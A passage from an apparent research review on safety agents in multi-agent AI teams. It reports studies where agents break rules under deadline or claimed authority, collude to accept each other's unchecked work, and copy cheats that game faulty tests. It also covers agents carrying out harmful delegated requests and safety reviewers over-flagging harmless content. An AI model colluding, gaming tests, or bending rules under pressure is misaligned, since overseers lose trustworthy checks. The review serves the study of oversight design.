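Most of the reduction comes from the last step, which suggests that often no agent on the team would act on a problem, even when one had noticed it.

The same steps account for only about 6% of the 15.2-point gain from the safety document. Teams with a document did not test the program or discover harm more often than teams without one. The document probably made each coder more cautious in its own part of the work, which would explain why its effect adds to that of a lead.

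These percentages are less certain than the total gains. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the remedies at random, so they can attribute the change in the safety score to the remedy. But they did not assign testing, discovering or fixing, so teams that did these things may also have differed in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 was also given each program's final score when it labelled the transcripts. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the score could still have affected which passages it picked out.

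A theoretical argument also supports giving one agent authority over the result. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that when several parties decide in turn and each contributes meaningfully, responsibility sometimes falls on more than one of them. It defines responsibility by whether a party could have prevented the outcome, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues measured whether agents tried to. The theory therefore doesn't predict their results, although it supports a similar remedy.

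### When the harm is harder to notice

The lead was much less effective on the news task. Teams had to recommend 50 articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The safety goal was to keep misinformation to 5% of the list, and the business goal was to reach 5 million views. A full list could not meet either goal. Only 45 articles were genuine, so at least 5 of the 50 (10%) had to be misinformation. The 50 most-viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views in total. The most popular articles were mostly false, so every team still had to choose between views and accuracy.

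On the news task, single agents scored 12.4 points higher on safety than standard teams. Adding a lead alone raised the team score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Adding the document alone raised it by 5.3 points, and adding both raised it by 8.5. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, but the largest on the sepsis task, so testing it only on the news task would have given no warning of the sepsis result.

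The lead may have had a weak effect partly because teams rarely noticed the problem, and an agent has little use for a right to repair if it doesn't know anything is wrong. On average, someone in the standard team discovered the misinformation in only 7% of runs, and with Mythos Preview nobody ever did. The mediation analysis also found no statistically significant effect through testing, discovering and fixing on this task, so diffusion of responsibility explains the news results less well than the sepsis results.

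Srinivasan and colleagues also returned to the ten consultancy tasks with teams of eleven or twelve agents. They used one neutral set of prompts and one that put business first. Some teams also had an independent ethics lead, which stood outside the normal chain of delegation and had explicit authority over the other agents.

Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored lower on ethics than a single agent under both sets of prompts. With an ethics lead, they scored higher than the single agent, and adding a safety document improved the result further. This is encouraging for a safety agent that works with performance agents, because the lead had to deal with a team under pressure to serve the client. It also suggests that giving the safety agent authority over the other agents' work could address the exclusion that Shen and colleagues observed, because agents have less scope to ignore a lead than a colleague's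 emails.

The evidence for newer models is more limited. Under business-first prompts, Opus 4.7 teams scored 0.81 to 0.95 points below a single agent on the seven-point scale, but scores were missing for 81 of the 150 single-agent runs. The gap remained when Srinivasan and colleagues used only the four scenarios with complete data. Most of the other models had smaller gaps, so the ethics lead had less to correct.

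### Teams whose members want different things

In the software experiments, every agent knew about both goals and worked for the team as a whole. The coders had no bonus to protect and no reason to undo the lead's changes. No run tested a long negotiation in which performance agents could keep pressing a safety agent for concessions. The results therefore show that a lead can overcome neglect, but provide less evidence about whether it could withstand opposition.

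Performance agents with their own instructions may be less willing to refer problems. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested eight models on ambiguous safety warnings. When instructed to maximise profit, the models rated the same situation as less severe and were 13.9 percentage points less likely to report it to the company's board, even though they were never told to ignore safety. An equally forceful instruction to pursue safety produced no comparable shift. A safety agent that waits for such colleagues to report problems would have a lower referral share than one that inspects the work itself.

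*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied a team in which one member did have a harmful goal. A coordinating agent could consult four others and decide whose advice to follow, but it could not change any files itself. One of the four gave risky advice, while the other three served the user. The safer agents were therefore in the majority, although none of them had a formal safety role.

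Even so, its advice seldom prevailed. When the coordinator consulted all four agents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%, or about 30% of the tasks where it was available. Mao and colleagues also looked at runs in which another agent's evidence contradicted the risky advice. The coordinator still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of these runs, averaged over 16 combinations of model and software. This average covers a small part of the data, since the coordinator did so in 760 of 27,826 runs.

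When the coordinator had to consult all four agents, it adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of tasks, down from 63.8%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread to later work fell by only five percentage points. Some of the extra agents supported the risky advice, so adding advisers may give less protection than a designer expects.

An operator who looked only at the harm done could also wrongly conclude that a team had listened to warnings from its safer agents. Mao and colleagues tested eight models with the same software. The two with the lowest harm scores, Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were also the two that most often followed advice that other evidence contradicted, in 92% and 100% of such cases.

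The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the coordinator corrected its course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when the correction came later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the team almost never reversed the harm. This favours a right to approve actions beforehand over a review afterwards, at least for actions that are hard to undo. However, in one set of tests, requiring verification before each action raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

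The coordinator still preferred the risky advice in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from its own family of models, but in only 3.3% after a correction from a different family. Mao and colleagues did not assign the corrections at random, so other differences between the tasks may contribute to this gap. Still, the result is a reason to try a safety agent from a different developer. Srinivasan and colleagues could not test this because all nine agents in each team ran on the same Claude model.

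### Models from other developers

Because Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, their remedies may work differently with other models. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 harmful requests to six models from different developers. Each model worked first alone and then as a pair, in which one copy could delegate the request to another. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the requests alone and 77.6% as a pair. GPT-5's rate rose from 22.4% to 36.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.4% to 4.1%, mostly because the first copy refused to pass the requests on.

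The delegating agent's prompt also pressured it to complete the task, so delegation does not explain the whole increase. When Ying and colleagues removed the pressure, DeepSeek's rate fell to 46.9%, still well above its rate when working alone.

They then tried to counter diffusion of responsibility by warning the delegating agent that it would answer for everything its partner did. DeepSeek's rate fell from 77.6% to 22.4%, but GPT-5's rose from 36.7% to 53.1%, possibly because the delegating agent put more effort into making its instructions look harmless, so its partner found less to object to. GPT-5's rise amounts to only eight of 49 requests, but it is still a reason not to rely on a prompt change that has worked for only one model.

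Models also differ in how they respond to colleagues on tasks unrelated to safety. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that simulated peers had reached a wrong answer. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such effect on any of the three sets. A safety lead that works well in a team of Claude agents may therefore need different instructions, or stronger powers, when it or its colleagues run on another model.

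## Does a safety reviewer give way to pressure from other agents?

A safety reviewer that drops an objection when its colleagues disagree may still disagree but go along with them (withholding), or it may have adopted their view as its own (internalisation). The team's messages look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ because only an agent that is withholding can still raise its objection later, or when someone asks it in private.

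### When a correct minority grows

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a team that has to choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each agent has a private view and makes a public statement in every round, but sees only the others' public statements. If most of these contradict its private view, the agent withholds that view with probability c and repeats the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer as its private view with probability a.

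An agent that states its own view is more likely to reconsider it the more disagreement it sees, and may then settle on either the correct or the incorrect answer. The net correction rate, γ, is the rate at which agents facing disagreement switch to the correct answer minus the rate at which they switch away from it.

Suppose only a few agents hold the correct view, so that each of them faces a majority against it. Internalisation removes some of them, at a rate of c × a. Open disagreement adds to them, at a rate of (1 − c) × γ. In each round, the size of the minority is therefore multiplied by:

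1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this factor is above 1, which requires the withholding rate to be below a critical level:

c* = γ/(γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the critical level is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. When agents withhold 40% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.2 + 0.36 = 1.16, and a small minority doubles in about five rounds. When they withhold 70% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, and the minority shrinks by about 60% over the same period. (In the full model, agents respond to a statement one round later. This slows both changes but does not move the critical level.)

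The table gives the critical level for other values.

| Internalisation rate (a) | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0 |

Withholding does little lasting damage if agents rarely internalise, because agents that kept quiet still disagree and can speak up in the next round. If agents never internalise and γ is positive, the critical level is 1, so a correct minority grows unless its members always withhold.

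The threshold appears only when each agent sees at least three others. One correct statement among three is never a majority, so other agents adopt it only if it leads them to reconsider. When each agent sees only one other, the one statement it hears counts as the majority view. Pressure to conform then helps correct agents as well as wrong ones, and the team can always recover from a wrong answer, though recovery becomes very slow as withholding approaches 100%.

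This is a reason to let a safety agent raise its concerns with performance agents one at a time instead of in a group chat. But the bargaining example suggests that separate talks hurt the safety agent if each settlement becomes the default for the next.

### What reasoning and instructions change

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models, using panels of five agents choosing between two job candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate. Each agent also had private notes, and most agents could identify the stronger candidate only if the panel combined its notes. In each of three rounds, an agent published a recommendation and could share one note. The researchers also asked the agent separately for its own answer and promised that nobody on the panel would see it. A safety agent is in a similar position when it knows of a failed test that the other agents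 have not seen.

Instructions clearly affected how much agents withheld. They withheld less when their prompt placed honest dissent above agreement, and more when it included a warning that the team would also judge them on cohesion. The less they withheld relative to the critical level, the more discussion improved on a simple vote. The same pattern appeared on two of three other task sets.

Models that reason before they answer withheld less often, but they internalised so often that they stayed above the critical level under every set of instructions. When the researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting in six models, withholding did not change consistently, but all six gained more from discussion than they had with reasoning on.

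The researchers also controlled withholding in four models by replacing the answers that agents published. When every agent had to repeat the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. When the researchers made every agent's private answer public, only teams running on GPT-4o-mini improved noticeably. Agents running on the other three models, which are newer, already published their private answers, so forcing a safety agent built on one of these models to reveal its private view would add little.

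Some of this apparent pressure may have been persuasion, because the withholding rate includes rounds in which an agent's private answer also changed. In the reasoning models, the notes that agents had shared supported the majority in most of these rounds, so an agent that changed its mind could have been following the evidence. That evidence was one-sided partly because reasoning models tended to share notes that supported their own answer.

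Panels also recovered from a wrong majority more often than the model predicts, and they did so when evidence from private notes reached the group. A safety agent will probably achieve more by showing the other agents the failed test than by repeating that the release is unsafe.

### When the other side has power over the reviewer

The agents on these panels had equal rank, but a safety agent may have to contradict someone who can overrule or replace it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this in a simulated company where an AI reviewer had to find the cause of an incident. A simulated colleague blamed an outside vendor, but the real cause was internal. Ten models acted as the reviewer, with 120 runs for each version of the colleague.

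The reviewer wrongly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when an intern made the claim, and in 20.0% when a vice-president with power over the reviewer made the same claim. Models differed widely in the vice-president runs. Grok 4.20 blamed the vendor in 8 of 12, while GPT-5.6 Terra and three other models never did.

A smaller test, with 12 runs in each condition, varied the colleague's title and power separately. The table shows how often the reviewer reached a wrong conclusion about the cause.

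| Colleague | With power over the reviewer | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | 50% | 25% |
| Engineer | 58% | 33% |

Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the more senior title lowered it by 8. If models deferred to senior people because they expected them to be better informed, the title should have had the larger effect. But the test is too small to settle this. The outcome differed in only eight of 24 matched pairs of runs, and in seven of those the error occurred only with power. If power had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

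In this smaller test, the reviewers' private conclusions were wrong exactly as often as their public ones, so they do not seem to have been hiding their disagreement. In the main experiment, reviewers facing the vice-president opened fewer of the records that could have disproved the claim. A manager would learn nothing new by asking such a reviewer in private about its concerns, but would learn more from a log of the evidence it had opened. Ma and colleagues also required an independent check of the evidence before the conclusion became official, and in 20 new runs with one model, nobody falsely blamed the vendor.

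Pressure can also affect who reviews the work. In another of the simulated workplaces, agents had to send a contract to a reviewer, and only one reviewer had access to the policy evidence the task required. The agents sent it to a different reviewer in 62.1% of 240 runs. The rate was 17% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 92% with Mistral Large 3. Ma and colleagues warn that routing like this can favour confidence over relevant ability. Removing time pressure helped more than any other change they tested.

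A safety agent that is open about its uncertainty could lose referrals to a more confident colleague in this way. The risk managers in Berg's bank study did not have this problem because a computer system chose which loans they saw.

### Pressure towards caution

Performance agents usually want a reviewer to approve their work, and some models resist this pressure well. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small open models judge whether content was safe. The models then judged the same content again after seeing verdicts, without reasons, from six simulated colleagues. When the colleagues disagreed with a model, it switched to "unsafe" in 75.3% of cases but to "safe" in only 16.8%.

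The pressure therefore mainly produced false alarms. For example, all six models labeled a question about the best way to gut a fish as safe when they answered alone, but switched to unsafe after the simulated colleagues called it unsafe.

Combining the models' votes did not help. A panel of all six flagged an item if at least four called it unsafe. The panel wrongly flagged 43% of harmless items when the simulated colleagues gave no verdict, and all of them when the colleagues called the items unsafe. Voting corrects mistakes that only a few reviewers make, but here the same message pushed most of the models toward the same wrong answer.

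The panel was much better at resisting pressure to approve harmful content. It missed 7.7% of harmful items when the colleagues called them safe, compared with 6.3% when they gave no verdict. But the average individual reviewer missed 22.1%, up from 8.2%. A team with only one safety agent can't rely on a panel, so its choice of model matters more. Of the six models, only Qwen2.5-7B gave way most of the time when pushed towards "safe".

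These models were already inclined to flag items. Working alone, they wrongly flagged 36% of harmless ones on average. Their task was also simpler than most safety reviews, since flagging a question about fish does not delay a release or cost a company money. A model that holds firm on content moderation might give way more easily on a product launch. Hu and Qu also tested proprietary models, whose responses varied widely.

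False alarms can eventually weaken a safety agent too, because they give managers a good reason to override it.

### Deadlines, budgets and claimed permission

The evidence is less reassuring for agents that have to finish a task while following a rule. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks governed by privacy, security and other rules, then pressured them to break those rules. Without pressure, six models averaged about 97% for compliance. The average fell by 48.8 percentage points when the requester claimed executive permission, and by 34.7 points when the request was urgent.

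All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better, but the results give little reason to expect that greater capability alone will solve the problem. Claimed permission reduced GPT-5's score from 99% to 40%, a larger drop than the older GPT-4o's, from 99% to 62%. Claude 3.5 held up best, at 79%.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found a different ranking of pressures. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing agent, instructed to keep costs low and delivery times short. An environmental regulation applied to purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

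When the prompt stated the regulation as a direct command with no penalty, 11 of the 12 models chose a certified supplier at least 96% of the time. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine could make models less compliant. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 100% to 34%, apparently because it compared the expected fine with the savings from not complying. Agents may make the same calculation about a safety rule if there is a stated penalty for breaking it.

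In the tests of employee pressure, the researchers also used a softer wording that mentioned the regulation but did not order the agent to follow it. With this wording and a small fine, an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. An employee who openly claimed the right to ignore the regulation had less success with some models. GPT-OSS-120B still followed the regulation 67% of the time, although Qwen 3.5 Flash did so only 12%.

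Authority was more effective when it appeared as part of the company's background rules. A board policy of putting cost first reduced five of the models to between 0% and 4%, however large the fine. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that models treat a blunt claim of authority as a challenge to the rule, but a deadline as a legitimate fact about the situation. If so, a performance agent may be able to sway the safety agent without arguing, just by mentioning that the release is due tonight.

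The two experiments used different models, tasks and wordings, so they do not show whether authority or urgency is stronger in general. In both, however, an ordinary business reason often made an agent set aside a rule it would otherwise have followed.

A standing instruction to obey the law whatever a user requests helped some models far more than others. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance by 76 percentage points and GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7. Under a deadline, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance.

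Okamoto and colleagues also found that when someone neutrally asked agents to check their answers again, many noncompliant agents switched to a certified supplier, while most compliant agents kept their choice. In 96% of violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its explanation. A safety agent that reads these explanations and asks for a second look could therefore correct some decisions without formal power.

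### Can one unyielding agent move a group?

A safety agent that never changes its position would probably have little effect on the other agents. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied groups of 12 agents, all running the small model Llama-3.1-8B, that had to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The agents met in pairs, remembered their last five meetings and earned points for making the same choice as their partner. The researchers then replaced some of them with agents that always dismissed the alert.

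The remaining agents' probability of dismissing a borderline alert rose from about 0.53 to 0.61 when two of the 12 agents always dismissed, and to 0.69 when six did. The effect faded after those agents left. The experiment did not include agents that always escalated. If the effect is similar in that direction, a single safety agent would move its colleagues by only a few percentage points, even among agents whose instructions rewarded agreement.

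An explicit rule influenced the agents' decisions much more than a stubborn minority did. When company policy required the agents to escalate an alert with a missing record, they dismissed it about 1% of the time. With six unyielding agents arguing for dismissal, the dismissal rate rose to only 5%. A clear written rule that covers the case may therefore protect a team better than an agent that keeps repeating its position.

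An agent that refuses to yield can also be wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them, and the outvoted model was right in 25.5% of these splits. Always siding with the outvoted model would have made the answers worse.

Safety decisions are different because allowing harm and delaying work needlessly rarely do the same amount of damage. Suppose a safety agent is right in 25.5% of the disputes in which the other agents outvote it. Stopping the work in these disputes would prevent harm 25.5% of the time and cause a needless delay 74.5% of the time, so it would be worthwhile if the harm were more than about three times as bad as the delay (0.745/0.255 = 2.9). A team that follows the majority ignores this difference.

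Another AI model may not be a good judge of such disputes. He and colleagues asked a language model to read the debates and decide when to overturn the vote, and its decisions made the answers less accurate than the vote alone. They suggest that the judge shared the debaters' blind spots. The argument for setting two opposed agents against each other assumes a neutral judge, and a model with those blind spots may not be neutral.

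### From right answers to conflicting goals

The pressures that matter most depend on the model and the agent's position. The small open models followed a group of colleagues easily, but mainly towards caution. Models that reason before answering seem more likely to change their minds than to hide their disagreement. Power over the reviewer affected only some of the models in the incident test. Deadlines had the broadest effect, but the agents in that experiment had instructions to deliver quickly and cheaply. A dedicated safety agent has no such goal, so it might resist a deadline better than they did.

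Most of these experiments also used tasks with a right answer, such as the true cause of the incident or the stronger of the panel's candidates. But a safety agent and a performance agent can agree on every fact and still have different goals, as in the sepsis task.

In the withholding model, a correct minority can grow because discussion draws agents towards the correct answer, an effect measured by γ. If a dispute is purely about how much risk to accept, and agents who reconsider are as likely to move towards the safety agent's position as away from it, then γ and the critical level are both zero, as in the last column of the table. The safety agent's side then cannot grow however openly it speaks, and it shrinks if its members sometimes withhold and internalise. If the other agents' instructions favour output, γ could be negative.

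Real disputes usually involve both facts and goals. A team has to estimate how large a risk is before deciding whether to take it, and the experiments on hidden evidence and false blame apply directly to that estimate. A safety agent could protect its estimate by examining the evidence and recording its own figure before hearing from other agents. The team would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and better evidence may not reduce the two sides' disagreement about that.

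## Does a safety agent's influence last over repeated dealings?

A team that accepts a risk once may judge the next risk by that decision. In the bargaining example, each settlement became the default for the next negotiation. The same drift can happen without negotiation, because the people or agents who check the work gradually change what they consider acceptable. The best-known cases are two accidents at NASA, which had a safety organisation at the time of each.

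### How a warning sign becomes normal

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had known for more than four years that the gas could erode these rings, because they had found such damage after the shuttle program's second flight.

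The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what followed the "normalization of deviance". Whenever engineers found erosion, they acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. But they compared each new case with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Damage slightly worse than last time seemed only slightly unusual, and over several years a cautious standard became a very risky one without anyone deciding to lower it.

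Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the erosion did not alarm the engineers. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with more, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that they seemed unlikely to recur, while others became so common that the shuttle seemed to be working as predicted. Every flight had anomalies of some kind, so one more did not stand out. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had also added a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and the shuttle's safe returns suggested that such fixes worked.

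The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before the accident were weak evidence that it was safe. If every flight had a 3% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still occur 48% of the time. Even with a 10% chance, they would occur 8% of the time.

A safety agent could drift in the same way. Suppose it objects to a software release only if the error rate is more than 10% higher than in the last release it approved. If the rate rises by 9% each time, the agent never objects, and after eight releases the rate has almost doubled (1.09^8 = 1.99). An agent that compared every release with the original error rate would object at the second increase.

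Vaughan's theory is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Engineers who see a feared problem do no harm over many flights should usually worry less about it, and the theory gives them no clear way to tell whether they are learning or drifting. To test the theory, researchers would need to know how many accepted anomalies never led to an accident. Vaughan acknowledges a similar difficulty in judging NASA's later reforms, since an accident draws attention to what went wrong rather than to the mistakes the reforms prevented.

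The theory may also understate the role of power. Engineers warned about the cold weather before Challenger's last flight but, Columbia Magazine reports, lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. They still saw the danger but were overruled. According to Astronomy, the leading explanation before Vaughan's was groupthink, in which members of a group put harmony first. That would make the accident mainly a result of pressure within one discussion. All three explanations may be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. Giving a safety agent more authority helps if it still objects, but does little if it no longer sees a problem.

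### A safety office paid by the program it checked

In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing another seven people. Foam had damaged shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance issue.

During Columbia's final flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticises this reversal of the burden of proof, because those who run a risky operation should have to show that it is safe. The board also found that the safety staff in the discussions were largely silent.

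It attributed their silence to their dependence on the shuttle program. NASA's programs bought safety services from the safety offices at its centers, so a program's budget affected how much checking it got, and the safety experts' jobs depended on the programs they oversaw. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters on safety, and was also supposed to assess their own work independently.

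The program could also waive its own technical requirements. NASA's list included 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in the past ten years. An old waiver works much like accepted erosion, because the exception stays in force after people stop thinking about the reasons for it.

NASA had heard similar criticism before. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but without that authority, and the centers' safety staff still got most of their funding from the programs. Reviews in 1990, 1999 and 2002 all found that NASA's safety function was not independent enough.

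Some of the other reforms worked at first. After Challenger, NASA hired more safety staff and got better at analysing trends. Vaughan describes how budget cuts later undid much of this, while the construction of the International Space Station put new pressure on the schedule. A switch to lighter inspections cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half. The safety staff kept their formal role but saw less of the work, so their influence eroded through a falling referral share.

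### The independent authority and what became of it

The board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. These powers go beyond an approval right because the authority would also control the standard it applied. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

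When NASA heard that the board would call for a new safety center, it began to design one, but the published report showed that the board wanted something else. According to Vaughan, the board's version was controversial inside NASA, partly because it did not fit people's ideas about who should be accountable. NASA nevertheless began giving the authority to individual experts. By May 2005, Rex Geveden, the official who held it, had delegated it to 44 of them, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005).

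In 2006, a new head of NASA ended this system and moved the authority into the existing engineering departments. The people who held it now knew the work better but were also closer to those they had to check. Their funding still comes from outside the program, and a dispute can go up to the head of the agency, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that a council reviewed the structure and the independent funding and decided to keep both.

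The formal safeguards therefore lasted more than a decade, but neither their survival nor the accident record settles whether the authority kept its influence. The shuttle lost two crews in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after that, before it retired in 2011. If the reforms had left the risk unchanged, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%.

### Agents that keep waiving a rule

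AI agents can get used to breaking a rule within a few rounds. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether they stop once the reason for breaking it is gone, with a setup from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). According to Cahyono, agents in that earlier study colluded in 94% of runs across ten models, either after an explicit agreement or because one agent privately relaxed the rule.

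In each episode, two agents each examined a piece of code and recorded whether it had a bug. They then exchanged messages and decided whether to accept each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, a record of every step the partner had taken. Each log had at least 2,000 characters and a message could have only 200, so an agent could follow the rule only by rejecting. But an agent earned 10 points if its verdict matched the true quality of its partner's work, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work was right. Because the work was usually correct, accepting it usually earned more points.

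After both agents had accepted in two episodes, Cahyono saved the pair's history and resumed it under different conditions to compare each pair with itself. The experiment used 45 histories, 15 from each of three models, and 1,325 runs. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted, which broke the rule.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
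|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continued) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stopped, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stopped, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour, which then continued without it. A penalty for each improper acceptance had no clear effect unless a message explained the violation, and even then only GPT-6-Luna mostly stopped.

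Replacing one agent only partly solved the problem. When the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected its partner's work, so the pair no longer colluded. But the agent that stayed still accepted its partner's work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs colluded every time in both cases. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

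Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion. Deleting only their past messages, their private reflections or the reasons for earlier verdicts failed to end it in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

The most effective remedy that kept the agents' memories was making the rule possible to follow. Cahyono removed the limit on message length, told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The agents immediately resumed proper checking. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek accepted none of 45 faulty pieces of work, and Gemini accepted two. Agents with wiped memories accepted none.

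The agents had therefore not become careless about whether the work was correct. Separate tests of GPT-6-Luna support this. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, no agent lied, even though telling the truth lost its partner 10 points. Cahyono considers it reasonable to accept a summary when the rule is impossible to follow, but sees a problem when agents keep doing so after the reward has stopped. The result also depends on the task. In a small pilot where agents searched databases, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped almost ended the collusion.

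The agents in this experiment decided whether to accept each other's work and earned the same kind of reward, so neither was a dedicated safety agent facing a performance agent. A dedicated safety agent has less to gain from leniency, and its instructions may give it a stronger reason to keep to the rule, so it might drift from the rule more slowly. It would be more like the agents in this experiment if its designers judged it by the team's results, much as NASA's safety staff relied on the shuttle program for money.

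### When other agents see a rejected cheat

A safety agent can make the right decision almost every time and still fail to change how the team works. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It was instructed not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

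Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Reversing the decision afterwards helped only partly. When the record showed that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the code stayed in the record, where it showed later agents a method that passed the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) still cheated.

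Some of those 59 agents might have cheated anyway. In an earlier experiment, agents read that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 33% of them cheated before seeing any teammate's work. The reviewer may therefore have prevented most of the extra cheating that an accepted example would have caused. But the team's cheating rate remained above the 7% that Vaid found among agents working alone.

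Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate posted a warning about a cheat in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record labeled it as accepted. A safety agent that reviews finished work would often give its warning after the cheat had been accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A designer therefore could not assume that a team of Claude agents would resist a different kind of cheat.

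### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

Some companies rotate staff so that nobody handles the same case for too long. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied a bank that regularly moved its loan officers to different borrowers. When officers expected to be reassigned, their reports became more accurate and included more bad news about borrowers' prospects of repaying. A successor could expose bad news that an officer had hidden, which would hurt the officer's career more than reporting it themselves.

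AI agents have no career to protect, so the prospect of rotation might not affect them. A new agent still brings fresh judgment, as the newcomers in Cahyono's experiment did, but that freshness may not last. Vaughan observes that newcomers who object to a practice may go along with it once they learn the reasoning behind it. Vaughan suggests that organisations should have outside researchers study their culture and should replace those researchers every year.

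Rotation can also remove the people who know enough to object. Before Columbia's last flight, the contractor Boeing moved some of its shuttle work from California to Houston, and few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. An October 2002 risk assessment had predicted the move would make flights riskier. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, this was the first flight on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. They estimated the foam damage with a computer model built for debris about 400 times smaller, and nobody asked their more experienced colleagues for help.

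A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that each decision since a safety agent's last reset adds 0.1 to the expected harm per decision, and that a reset destroys knowledge worth 20. If the agent makes T decisions between resets, the average cost per decision is roughly:

0.1 × T/2 + 20/T

This total is lowest at T = 20, where it equals 2. Resetting twice as often or half as often raises it to 2.5. If the lost knowledge were worth four times as much, the best interval would only double, to 40 decisions.

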